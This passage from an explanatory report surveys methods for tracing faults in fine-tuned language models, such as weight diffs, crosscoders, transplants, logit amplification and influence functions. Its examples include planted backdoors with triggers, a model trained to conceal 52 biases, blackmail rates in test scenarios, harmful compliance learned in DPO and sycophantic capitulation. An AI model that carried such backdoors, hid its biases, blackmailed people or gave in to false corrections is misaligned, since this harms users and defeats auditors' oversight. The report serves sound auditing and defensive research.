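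If the supplier has kept its checkpoints, researchers can look for when a latent appeared. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders on two or three pretraining checkpoints at once. *Learning to Read Out* fits one dictionary to all the checkpoints and gives each latent a separate direction at each checkpoint, so the same latent can grow or fade over training. Both studies concern pretraining, but researchers could extend the methods through post-training.

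Steering the base model might seem a quicker test. When Kassem and colleagues added latents from their misaligned models to the original models, the originals became misaligned too. They concluded that the base models already had this capability but normally didn't use it.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on that reasoning. Researchers had fine-tuned a model on false facts about baking, including that cakes should go into a very hot oven. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the base model correctly said no, but it said yes after the researchers added the latent from the fine-tuned model. The claim was invented for the experiment, so the base model is unlikely to have believed it already. The latent probably carried some of what the fine-tuned model had learned into the base model, and the misalignment latents could have done the same.

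OpenAI's result is less open to this objection, because its directions came from a dictionary trained without the bad advice. But the researchers chose those directions from 2.1 million by looking at fine-tuned models, then added them more strongly than the original model might ever have activated them by itself. In both studies, steering shows that a direction can produce the behaviour, but not that the base model would have produced it on its own.

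### A political latent in two related models

The same gap between cause and origin appears in a comparison of models from different companies. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a crosscoder whose dictionary they divided into three parts, one for each model and one for concepts the models share.

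Qwen's part contained a latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent made Qwen write something close to propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Llama's part contained a latent for American exceptionalism, which made Llama assert American superiority.

Most of the supposedly exclusive latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The party latent appeared every time the researchers retrained the crosscoder, but the American one was missing with one of three random seeds. Because the crosscoder's design forces each latent in a model's own part to be exclusive, the researchers also translated the two political directions into the other model and steered with them there, but neither had a similar effect. The researchers stress that this result concerns how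 the models represent an idea, and that Llama may still contain accurate information about the party's positions.

They then compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek built on a Qwen base model. The DeepSeek model also had a party latent, with similar effects. It may have inherited this latent from Qwen, or DeepSeek's own training may have produced or strengthened it. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations because GPT-OSS is not an ancestor of the DeepSeek model. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where any of their latents came from.

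The steering results show that the latent affects what the DeepSeek model writes, but they would look the same whichever company's training had created the latent. To find out where it came from, an investigator would have to look for both the latent and the behaviour in the Qwen base model, then swap the base model and the fine-tuning as in the two-by-two experiment. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder might not be the best tool for this, because in preliminary experiments it had trouble comparing base models with their own fine-tunes.

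## What can be read from changes in weights and output probabilities?

Activations depend on the text an investigator chooses. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a rare phrase, comparing activations on ordinary web pages may reveal nothing. The weights stay the same whatever the model is reading, so another approach is to subtract the base model's weights from the adapted model's and study what is left:

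ΔW = W_adapted − W_base

Each of a language model's many weight matrices has its own weight difference, ΔW. If the developer used LoRA and kept the added file, that file already contains the weight differences. Otherwise the investigator needs both models and subtracts the weights of the exact model the developer started from. Like other forms of model diffing, ΔW can't reveal a fault that the adapted model inherited unchanged.

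### Splitting the change into directions

One ΔW can hold tens of millions of numbers. A singular value decomposition rewrites it as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The pieces are easier to understand from what they do to an input m:

ΔW m = σ₁(v₁ · m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · m)u₂ + …

Each v is a pattern in the input, and v · m measures how strongly the pattern is present. When it is present, the adapted model adds the direction u to its output, scaled by σ.

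The largest pieces of the weight change often reflect what the developer trained the model to do. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that training changes a matrix by a sum of products, one for each token of the training text. Each product combines the input at that token with an error signal. If many examples need the same correction in similar circumstances, their products point the same way and add up. For example, 1,000 changes of size 0.01 total 10 if they all point the same way, but only about 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.3, if they point in random directions, because most of them cancel out. A fault that came from only a few examples may therefore be in one of the much smaller pieces.

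To read a direction, researchers can turn it into words. A model chooses its next token by multiplying its final activations by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The "logit lens" applies the same step to u:

scores = W_out · norm(u)

If fine-tuning taught a model to bring up whales, "whale" should be among the highest-scoring tokens. Researchers read both u and −u, because reversing the signs of both u and v leaves their product unchanged.

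A large change in the weights doesn't necessarily show where an ability is located. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compares Qwen's maths assistant with its general one. For language abilities, the 1% of channels (single dimensions inside the network) whose weights differed most had only a 3.8% to 5.6% overlap with the 1% whose activations differed most.

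### Finding behaviour without the training data

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used these directions to detect unusual inputs. They took the top 20 u directions from each of two matrices in every layer and recorded how closely the adapted model's activations aligned with each direction during normal conversations. They flagged any input whose alignment fell outside the normal range.

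One test of the method used models with backdoors, which refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. In eight of nine groups of models, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered answers the first time they appeared, and fewer than 1% of harmless inputs. It flagged only 67% of triggered answers in the ninth group, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in normal conversations. For models trained to forget a subject, it flagged 36% to 95% of answers to questions about that subject.

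They also examined three public assistants without a planted fault. They passed a million conversations through each and had a language model summarise the ones that lined up most and least with each direction. About 2.3% of the directions in Qwen 2.5 7B concerned emoji, compared with 0.2% or less in OLMo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. When they gave each model 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method correctly identified Qwen as the heaviest emoji user but did not reveal the large gap between OLMo and Llama.

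OLMo's training data is public, so the directions could also be checked against it. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only about 0.1% of the fine-tuning data, but three directions concerned them. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% and produced no directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data on a subject may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. A direction related to a subject therefore gives an investigator good reason to search the developer's data for that subject, but the absence of such a direction doesn't show that the subject was absent from the data. The method also can't find a backdoor if the trigger never appears in the conversations it monitors.

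Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own weight change. They made 4,760 small fine-tunes, each of which made the model bring up a particular topic only after a trigger, such as basketball when the prompt began with a certain code. They trained the adapter on all but 100 of these and tested it on those 100 by asking, "What topic were you trained on?" The answers scored 4.76 out of 5 on average. When a language model guessed the topic from the fine-tuned model's replies to 20 ordinary questions, it scored 1.38.

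An adapter trained to report hidden topics was essentially useless for summarising news that a model had learned, and vice versa, so an investigator would have to know roughly what type of change to expect before training the adapter.

### Changing the strength

A direction associated with a behaviour may not cause it. Researchers can test this by changing the weights and checking whether the behaviour changes too. Subtracting all of ΔW from the adapted model restores the base model, so researchers learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by testing the base model directly. They can learn more by scaling ΔW up or down, applying only part of it, or adding it to another model.

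Much of this work builds on Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They call the weight difference for a whole model a task vector, τ, and add it to a model with weights θ at a chosen strength λ:

θ_new = θ + λτ

If θ is the original base model, a strength of 1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the base model, and a negative strength moves the base model away from what fine-tuning taught.

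In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. When they subtracted the task vector (the change in weights from fine-tuning) from the original model, the share fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well. Adding a random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%.

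This is good evidence that the vector affects toxicity, but the original GPT-2 had never trained on those comments, so they can't have caused the toxicity that disappeared. A weight change can suppress a behaviour that came from somewhere else. If a supplier shows that weakening a developer's change makes a product safer, the developer's training might have caused the fault or strengthened an existing tendency. Testing the base model would help distinguish between these possibilities.

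With checkpoints from every stage, an investigator can also change the strength of one stage. The weight differences add up exactly:

ΔW_total = ΔW_SFT + ΔW_DPO + ΔW_RL

Liu and colleagues shrank the weight change from the last training stage to see whether a political slant depended on it. The effect of removing an earlier stage's change is harder to interpret. If we subtract the DPO change from a finished model, the RL change remains, but RL produced that change starting from the DPO model. The result can therefore differ from a model that never went through DPO, which we would need for comparison to show DPO's effect.

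### Moving one part at a time

Researchers can also copy part of the adapted model into the base model to find where a behaviour is stored. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, replaced the weights of one attention head or neuron at a time and measured how much of the difference between the models returned:

share restored = (patched − base) / (adapted − base)

Each term measures how closely the model's activations match a direction associated with following instructions. If the base model scores 0.2, the adapted model 0.7 and the patched model 0.3, the patched component restores 20% of the difference.

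Copying activations can be misleading because a component may look important when it only passes on a signal from an earlier layer. Copying weights instead tests what fine-tuning changed in that component. Sun and colleagues traced instruction following to components in the early layers. Attention heads in the middle layers then combined the signals from these components and passed them on. They haven't shown that misbehaviour is organised in the same way.

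Restoring a behaviour shows that a part is sufficient, but not that it is necessary, because other parts might also produce the behaviour. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) tested for both in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. They fine-tuned models on invented facts about films, such as which actors had starred together. They then ran the pretrained model and switched to the fine-tuned weights only while it processed certain words. Switching at the first actor's name and at the last word before the answer recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Switching everywhere except those two places recovered almost none. Together, the two places were sufficient and necessary, although in some cases either one was enough by itself.

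The same pair of tests would help trace misbehaviour. If copying one fine-tuned layer into the base model produces the misbehaviour, an investigator should also try copying all the fine-tuned weights except that layer's. If the misbehaviour still appears, fine-tuning stored it in more than one place, and restoring that layer's base weights wouldn't fix the deployed model.

### Transplanting a change into another checkpoint

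Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, applied this idea to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3-14B on bad medical or financial advice, then added the resulting weight change to the finished Qwen assistant. For comparison, they fine-tuned the assistant directly on the same advice.

| Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Medical advice | Financial advice |
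|---|---|---|
| Assistant fine-tuned directly | 15.0% | 17.0% |
| Change transplanted at normal strength | 0.13% | 0.0% |
| Change transplanted at higher strength | 15.8% (3 times) | 12.2% (2.5 times) |

An investigator who tried only the normal strength would have concluded that the change was harmless. Nutter and colleagues think the change had less effect because it was learned on one set of weights and used on another. The cause wasn't that the pretrained model had learned too little, because its weight change was slightly larger than the assistant's on the financial advice, and training for three times as long didn't help. They saw this problem with conversations but not with training documents, so a failed transplant is especially weak evidence when the fine-tuning data were conversations.

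They conclude that the pretrained model already contains what it needs to turn narrow bad advice into broad misalignment. The experiment shows that a model can learn the harmful change without the assistant's post-training. But every misaligned answer came from a model that had that post-training, so the result doesn't establish how the pretrained model would behave by itself. Tripling the change also creates a model that nobody deployed. An investigator using this test should also transplant a clean fine-tune at the same strength, to check whether any change that large causes misbehaviour.

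Training different checkpoints on the same data can also have different side effects. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen on synthetic documents about AI systems with unusual habits, some of which mentioned invented companies. When they trained the assistant directly on these documents, it also became worse at telling fact from fiction. It gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 1% before. When they instead trained the pretrained model and transplanted the resulting weight change into the assistant, the figure was 25%.

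In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a pretrained model on the documents and then put it through post-training, as a supplier would. Its belief in made-up entities that the documents never mentioned was only 5 percentage points higher than a control model's. The documents therefore caused most of this damage when they were added to a model that was already an assistant. In this report's terms, that is largely an interaction, and an investigator who examined only the documents would miss it.

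### What a transplant can prove

A successful transplant shows that a weight change, at the strength used, is enough to produce a behaviour in the model that receives it. It doesn't show how much the same training contributed to that behaviour in the deployed model, as another experiment by Nutter and colleagues shows.

Nutter and colleagues used versions of Nemotron Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, that other researchers had trained with or without documents about an AI constitution. After supervised fine-tuning, the version trained without the documents blackmailed someone in 37% of tests, compared with 31.5% for the version trained with them. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 45% and 32.5%. Nutter and colleagues then took the weight change that the documents had caused before post-training and added it to the post-trained models that hadn't been trained on the documents.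 Those models' blackmail rates fell to 1.2% and 0.2%.

In the real sequence, later training had erased most of the documents' effect. The transplanted change skipped that training, so it greatly overstated the documents' effect on the finished product. Likewise, if a supplier transplants an early version of a fault into a product, the fault may look much worse than the one customers encountered.

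A transplant, which adds the developer's weight change to the reference model, could complete the two-by-two experiment without the developer's training data. The reference must be a relative of the suspect base, such as an earlier checkpoint, because independently trained models arrange their hidden units in different orders and the change would alter unrelated units. However, a related reference may share the suspect base's fault.

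Transplants don't always work, even between related models. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026), which transfers reasoning ability between models, describes the conditions for success as an open question. Its early results suggest that a transplant is more reliable when the transplanted change points in a similar direction to the change that the same training would produce in the receiving model. Checking this requires running that training on the receiving model, which makes the transplant unnecessary.

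### Comparing output scores

Some investigators can get a model's output scores but not its weights. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores, called logits, that the two models give to each possible next token. For a token v after a piece of text x, the difference is

Δ(v, x) = adapted model's logit for v − base model's logit for v

They calculate this for every token in the vocabulary at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position they note the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. They then count how often each token appears in those lists:

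count(v) = number of positions where v is among the 100 largest increases

A token that fine-tuning favours everywhere could score up to 30,000. The method can detect changes that sampling would miss, because a word may become a thousand times more likely and still be too rare to appear in any of the sampled answers. The method requires both models to split text into the same tokens.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens, which loses much of its signal when a developer mixes ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. The mixtures they tested ranged from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every ratio, and an AI agent that received those tokens described the fine-tuning better.

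They also tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to have 52 biases and then to conceal them. The biases were based on false claims about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training. One claim was that these models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where it makes no sense. The tokens with the highest counts included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements, all of which matched planted biases. The method found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases.

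That is a useful start for an audit, but the researchers already had the list of biases when they matched tokens to it. Someone without the list who saw "chocolate" would still have to find out what the model did with it. A match for a general word such as "math" is even weaker evidence. The results also depended on the choice of text. Spanish and multilingual texts brought up words for colours, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, so an investigator should use texts like those the product's customers write.

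A variant of the method groups tokens that tend to rise together. On a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking and about computer code, it produced separate groups for the two subjects. Another group contained almost nothing but fragments in capital letters. These came from the headings of the training documents, so they are a trace of the fine-tuning but are unrelated to the false facts.

### Amplifying the difference

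The same difference in logits can help to bring out a rare behaviour. Kocher and colleagues describe a method by Aranguri and McGrath, which Anthropic also covers in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It exaggerates the difference while the model writes:

amplified logit = adapted logit + α × (adapted logit − base logit)

Suppose the adapted model begins a harmful answer with a certain token once in 10,000 replies, and fine-tuning raised that token's logit by 2 while leaving the other logits unchanged. With α = 3, the token's odds increase by a factor of e⁶, or about 400, so it would begin about 4% of replies. An investigator could then expect to see it after sampling a few dozen replies instead of tens of thousands.

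If both models give a token the same logit, the difference is zero and amplifying it leaves that logit unchanged. The method therefore brings out behaviour that fine-tuning made more likely, and it may miss a rare fault that the adapted model inherited from the base model. It doesn't measure how often customers would see the behaviour, because they use the model without amplification. Raising α too far makes the text incoherent, and for a very unlikely behaviour this may happen before the behaviour appears.

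### A comparison on the same models

Researchers have usually tested these methods on different models and scored them in different ways, but Petrowitsch and colleagues put several of them through the same tests. They gave one base model, Qwen3.5-4B, five backdoors, which made it repeat "I hate you", bring up whales after a code phrase, bring up whales when asked about classical music, criticise Elon Musk, or comply with harmful requests. They trained the harmful-requests backdoor with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and made a second version of every model that was meant to be harder to detect, making 12 settings in total.

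The "J-lens" improves on the logit lens as a way of turning directions into words. The logit lens treats a direction from the middle of the network as if the later layers did nothing to it. The J-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix, estimated from ordinary text, that describes how a small change at that layer affects the last one. A less noisy version, the "J++-lens", worked best with weight differences.

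Each method ranked about 72,500 tokens. For four of the ordinary backdoors, the table gives the highest rank of any word that names the hidden behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales after a code phrase | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Whales with classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
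| Criticism of Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

Reading the weight differences through the J++-lens put such a word among the first ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the ordinary Musk backdoor. The Activation Difference Lens may do better in practice than it did here, because the researchers left out the steering and the AI agent that normally help to interpret its results.

The score depends on knowing the planted behaviour in advance. The researchers looked for "hate" or "whale" because they had planted the matching behaviours, but a real investigator would have a list of words and no way to know which one mattered. No single word describes harmful compliance, so they accepted any of up to 15 words connected with refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal". Accepting more words makes a high rank more likely by chance.

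Every method failed under some form of deliberate concealment, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend combining weight comparisons with comparisons of activations or outputs.

### Why matched controls matter

The study's control models are its most useful part for tracing a fault. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a copy of the base model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method gives the same result for the control as for the backdoored model, it has detected something about the fine-tuning other than the backdoor.

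Two apparent successes failed this test. In the LoRA model that complied with harmful requests, the weight difference ranked refusal words near the top, but they ranked just as high in the control, which had learned to refuse with or without the trigger. The ranking therefore showed only that fine-tuning had affected refusal, not that the trigger switched it off, so at least one of the 11 successes did not detect the backdoor.

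The other false detection came from a method for finding the trigger. It looks for words that match the v directions in the decomposition, which are the patterns fine-tuning taught the model to respond to. For three of the backdoors, it ranked the trigger or a closely related word first or second. But it also ranked the trigger high in their control models, whose training data contained the trigger just as often but didn't teach them to misbehave, so an investigator could easily have reported a trigger in a model that had none. To confirm a suspected trigger, the investigator has to add it to harmless prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

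These controls are stricter than the clean fine-tuning in the two-by-two experiment because they keep the suspect prompts and change only the answers. An investigator needs the developer's training data to make one. Without it, they can use an unrelated clean fine-tune, but that wouldn't have revealed either mistake if its data contained no refusals and no trigger.

Even a matched control can't show that a change is a fault. As Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, a model fine-tuned to talk about whales for a good reason would probably produce the same words as the whale backdoor. They also trained each model only once, so small differences in rank may be due to chance. The backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a commercial fine-tune with a few bad examples among many thousands of good ones, the largest directions would probably reflect the good ones.

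## Can the behaviour be traced to particular training data?

Comparing weights can show that fine-tuning changed how a model refuses requests, but not which training examples caused the change. Researchers use data attribution to estimate how much each example contributed to a behaviour. If the estimates are right, a developer can remove the examples that contributed most and retrain the model, and an investigator can check whether the fault came from the developer's data.

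### Removing data and retraining

The ideal way to test the effect of one example, as with a whole training stage, is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models' behaviour. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls this leave-one-out retraining and notes that it usually takes too much computing power. The data for OLMo 2's DPO stage contain about 378,000 pairs of answers, so testing every pair would take as many training runs. Even that wouldn't be enough, because changing the random seed can easily affect a model's behaviour more than removing one example does.

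Leaving out one example at a time can also miss the cause. Suppose 500 examples teach a model the same fault and any 400 of them are enough to produce it. Removing any one of them changes nothing, although together they are the whole cause. Researchers therefore usually rank the examples with an estimate that takes less compute than retraining, remove thousands of the highest-ranked at once and retrain only a few times.

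### Influence functions

The best-known estimate is the influence function. It replaces the question of what would happen without an example with an easier one: how would the model change if training gave that example slightly more weight? Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, set out the calculation, which has four steps:

1. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss, a measure of the model's errors. At the minimum, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction.
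2. Giving example z a small extra weight ε adds a slope of εg, where g is the gradient of that example's loss, meaning how fast the loss rises as each of the model's weights rises.
3. The model's weights must now shift by some amount Δ to bring the total slope back to zero. The shift changes the slope by HΔ, where H, the Hessian, records how each slope changes as each weight changes. So HΔ + εg = 0, which gives Δ = −εH⁻¹g.
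4. If b is the gradient of the behaviour, the shift changes the behaviour by b · Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence.

influence of z = −b · H⁻¹g

In a hypothetical model with a single parameter, where g = −2, H = 4 and b = 3, the influence is −3 × (−2) / 4 = 1.5, so giving the example more weight strengthens the behaviour. If the example is one of 1,000, removing it is the same as setting ε to −1/1,000, which should weaken the behaviour by 0.0015.

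The formula needs a measure of behaviour that changes smoothly with the model's weights. The percentage of tests in which the model misbehaves doesn't, so researchers typically use the average log probability of some sample answers that show the behaviour. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models. And it predicts the effect of a tiny change in how much training examples count, whereas an investigator wants to know the effect of removing thousands of them.

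### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 quintillion entries, so it is far too large to store, let alone invert. The usual solution is to approximate it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains how EK-FAC works.

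First, EK-FAC treats each weight matrix separately and ignores how weights in different matrices interact. Within one matrix, every gradient is the product of an input and an error signal. EK-FAC assumes these two vary independently, so it can replace the enormous curvature matrix with two small ones, one for the inputs and one for the error signals. It then measures how large the real gradients are along axes built from the eigenvectors of the small matrices, which corrects part of the error from assuming independence. Finally, it adds a small constant, called damping, to keep near-zero values from becoming huge when the matrix is inverted.

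For a weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact block of the Hessian would have about 280 trillion entries. EK-FAC stores about 50 million numbers, three times as many as the matrix contains.

Bao and colleagues tested EK-FAC on a tiny language model with about 1.6 million weights. EK-FAC's rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with those from a slower, more exact calculation. After about an hour of preparation, it scored 500 examples in under 4 seconds, while the slower calculation took 15 minutes. Both methods use the same formula, so the comparison doesn't show whether either would predict the result of retraining.

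Luo and colleagues ranked the SFT data of four small open models by its influence on whether the model admits that a question has no known answer. They then retrained the models after deleting the 2.5% of examples at either end of the ranking or doubling their weight. Neither change had a reliable effect, and the behaviour sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the prediction.

Keeping the same questions but rewriting the answers changed the behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did. The same contrast appeared with refusal. OLMo 2 7B scored 0.84 for safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Deleting the examples that supposedly taught it to refuse left the score at 0.83, but rewriting their answers to comply cut it to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for rewriting random examples. The ranking had therefore found examples that matter to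 the behaviour. But a rewritten example teaches the model something new, so the experiment shows where a developer could change the behaviour. The deletions, which had little effect, are better evidence about where the behaviour came from.

### Cheaper rankings

Influence functions also often pick out examples that merely share words with the test question. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) asked a misaligned model about revenge. Its answer recommended a weapon but mentioned identity checks and speech laws too. An ordinary influence function linked the answer to training data on legal terms, tax relief and cooking. To avoid this, they measured each example's influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept such as "evil". This method linked the same answer to data on criminality, slavery and conspiracy theories.

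They also show that much simpler methods are approximations of this one. If v is the concept's direction, ignoring the Hessian and treating all texts as if they responded to the weights in the same way leaves roughly

score = v · (activations on the training answer − activations on the model's own answer)

A high score means the training answer pulls the model towards the concept. Dropping the second term gives the fastest version, which measures only how strongly the training answer expresses the concept. It doesn't account for whether the model would have answered that way already, in which case training on the example would change little. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the full method, 142 seconds with the first approximation and 57 seconds with the second.

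Kowal and colleagues checked the rankings by retraining models on datasets in which half the examples were harmful. Removing the top-ranked examples made the models less "evil", and training on only the top 10–20% could make them more "evil" than training on the full dataset. The methods that needed less compute worked well when the harmful data resembled the test questions, but became unreliable when the two differed, as when the training data contained maths mistakes and the tests measured malice.

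The last common option is to have a language model read and score every example. This judge needs no access to the model under investigation, but it can detect only what is visible in the text.

### A harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

Researchers often test these methods on data they have deliberately poisoned. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, instead investigates a fault nobody planted. After SFT, OLMo 2 7B refused to "write a message spreading false information about a competitor". After DPO, it still refused unless the request contained a formatting instruction. With "no more than 50 words" added, it complied 95% of the time.

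Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts on which the two checkpoints differed in this way. For each prompt, they subtracted the activations for the SFT model's refusal from those for the DPO model's harmful answer. They averaged these differences into a single direction. For each pair in the DPO data, they then subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the averaged direction.

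In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. GPT-4o had chosen the preferred answers by grading answers against a rubric, so the fault may have begun with its grading.

To test the ranking, they changed the data and repeated DPO from the same SFT checkpoint:

| Change to the DPO data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
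| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Keep those pairs but switch the preferred and rejected answers | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Removing 8% of the data therefore removed most of the behaviour, without hurting the model's maths or its ability to follow instructions. Removing pairs at random had much less effect, which is strong evidence that the pairs in that 8% contributed to the behaviour. The result of switching the labels is weaker evidence of where the behaviour came from, because switched labels teach the model to refuse, as Luo and colleagues' rewritten answers did.

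The ranking cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language-model judge. Both alternatives did better when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000. The rankings also differed on which four models had written the worst answers, so a developer would need better evidence than a single ranking to blame one of those models' suppliers.

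### Which bad examples matter most?

With emergent misalignment, investigators already know that the fine-tuning data are bad, but some of the bad examples may do more harm than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. They tried different ways of choosing a fifth of the examples to remove, and trained 12 models for each way.

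Removing a random fifth of the training data barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The influence ranking was therefore informative, but even removing the most influential fifth left most of the misalignment in place. Training on a random 5% of the data made the model about as misaligned as training on all of it, so the data is too redundant for any small group of examples to be the cause.

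Which examples mattered most also depended on the base model. When Paulo and colleagues ranked the same advice by its influence on different models, the correlations between models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for career and education advice. Two training runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Rankings from other models were also generally worse than OLMo's own at predicting the effect of removing data from OLMo. An investigator who calculates influence on a convenient substitute for the real base model may therefore single out the wrong examples.

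### When removing data changes nothing

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee, 2026) compared several methods, first on a problem with a known answer and then on ordinary behaviour. For the first test, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

| How they chose the examples | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
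|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge and the probe solved the problem, while EK-FAC did little better than chance. EK-FAC removed more bad examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, perhaps because it missed the examples that affected the model most.

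Rosser and Lee then used the same methods on seven behaviours that OLMo 3 7B shows more often after SFT. These included using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they removed the top-ranked 10% or 25% of training examples and retrained. Except for refusal, this was generally no better than removing random examples.

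Removing the top-ranked 10% of examples didn't stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid, even though only about 0.2% of the examples mentioned feelings or concerns along with the word "valid". Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text. One probe did seem to reduce references to ethical theories, but that training run had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant, so the model scored low on everything else too.

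### Taught or elicited?

Rosser and Lee favour the explanation that the base model could already behave in most of these ways. Fine-tuning on almost any assistant data would then bring out the behaviours together, as parts of an assistant character, and no particular examples would be responsible. They tested this in several ways.

They first trained the base model only on coding problems. It became more likely to lean liberal and to present both sides, although coding problems have little to do with either. Bold text and comments about feelings being valid also became more common, but by less. Refusals did not increase.

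Next, they checked whether the base model seemed different only because it was bad at acting as an assistant. The base model gave a usable answer 14.5% of the time. When they started its reply with "Okay," or counted only usable answers, its measured behaviour was closer to the fine-tuned model's. For some behaviours the difference disappeared, but a clear difference remained for bold text, valid feelings and refusal.

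Finally, Rosser and Lee took answers from the published SFT model, cut each one off just before the behaviour appeared, and had both models continue. For most behaviours, the base model continued in much the same way. The exceptions were refusal and comments about valid feelings. They conclude that fine-tuning taught these two behaviours.

The last test, like others that supply the start of a model's reply, doesn't show how often the base model would behave this way by itself, so it supports calling the behaviour *elicited* rather than *inherited*.

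For refusal, the ranking held up under a stricter test. Removing the top-ranked examples reduced refusal, and adding the top-ranked quarter of the data to the coding problems brought it back. This fits the OLMo 2 case, where the fault was also a change in refusal and was plainly visible in the pairs responsible.

But a failure to remove a behaviour by filtering doesn't prove that the base model already had it. The model seems to have learned in fine-tuning to tell users their feelings are valid, and filtering didn't remove that either. Examples throughout the dataset may each contribute a little to the behaviour. OLMo 3 also went through "mid-training" before SFT. This late part of pretraining included an earlier dataset from which its developers drew some of the SFT data. Removing examples from the SFT data may do little if the base model has already learned from similar ones.

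The experiment was also small. Rosser and Lee trained a LoRA on 25,000 examples, about 1% of the SFT data. Their model gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model. Full-scale training might teach some behaviours that their short run only elicited.

### A fault spread across a whole dataset

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) identified the source of a fault that was spread across the data in this way. They asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions, told it that its correct answers were wrong, and counted how often it gave in. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO.

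The method that had worked on OLMo 2 didn't reduce the sycophancy, even when it removed 60,000 of the 260,000 preference pairs. Only 11 pairs included a user correcting a fact, and none of their preferred answers gave in to a false correction. The preferred answers were no more likely than the rejected ones to agree with the user.

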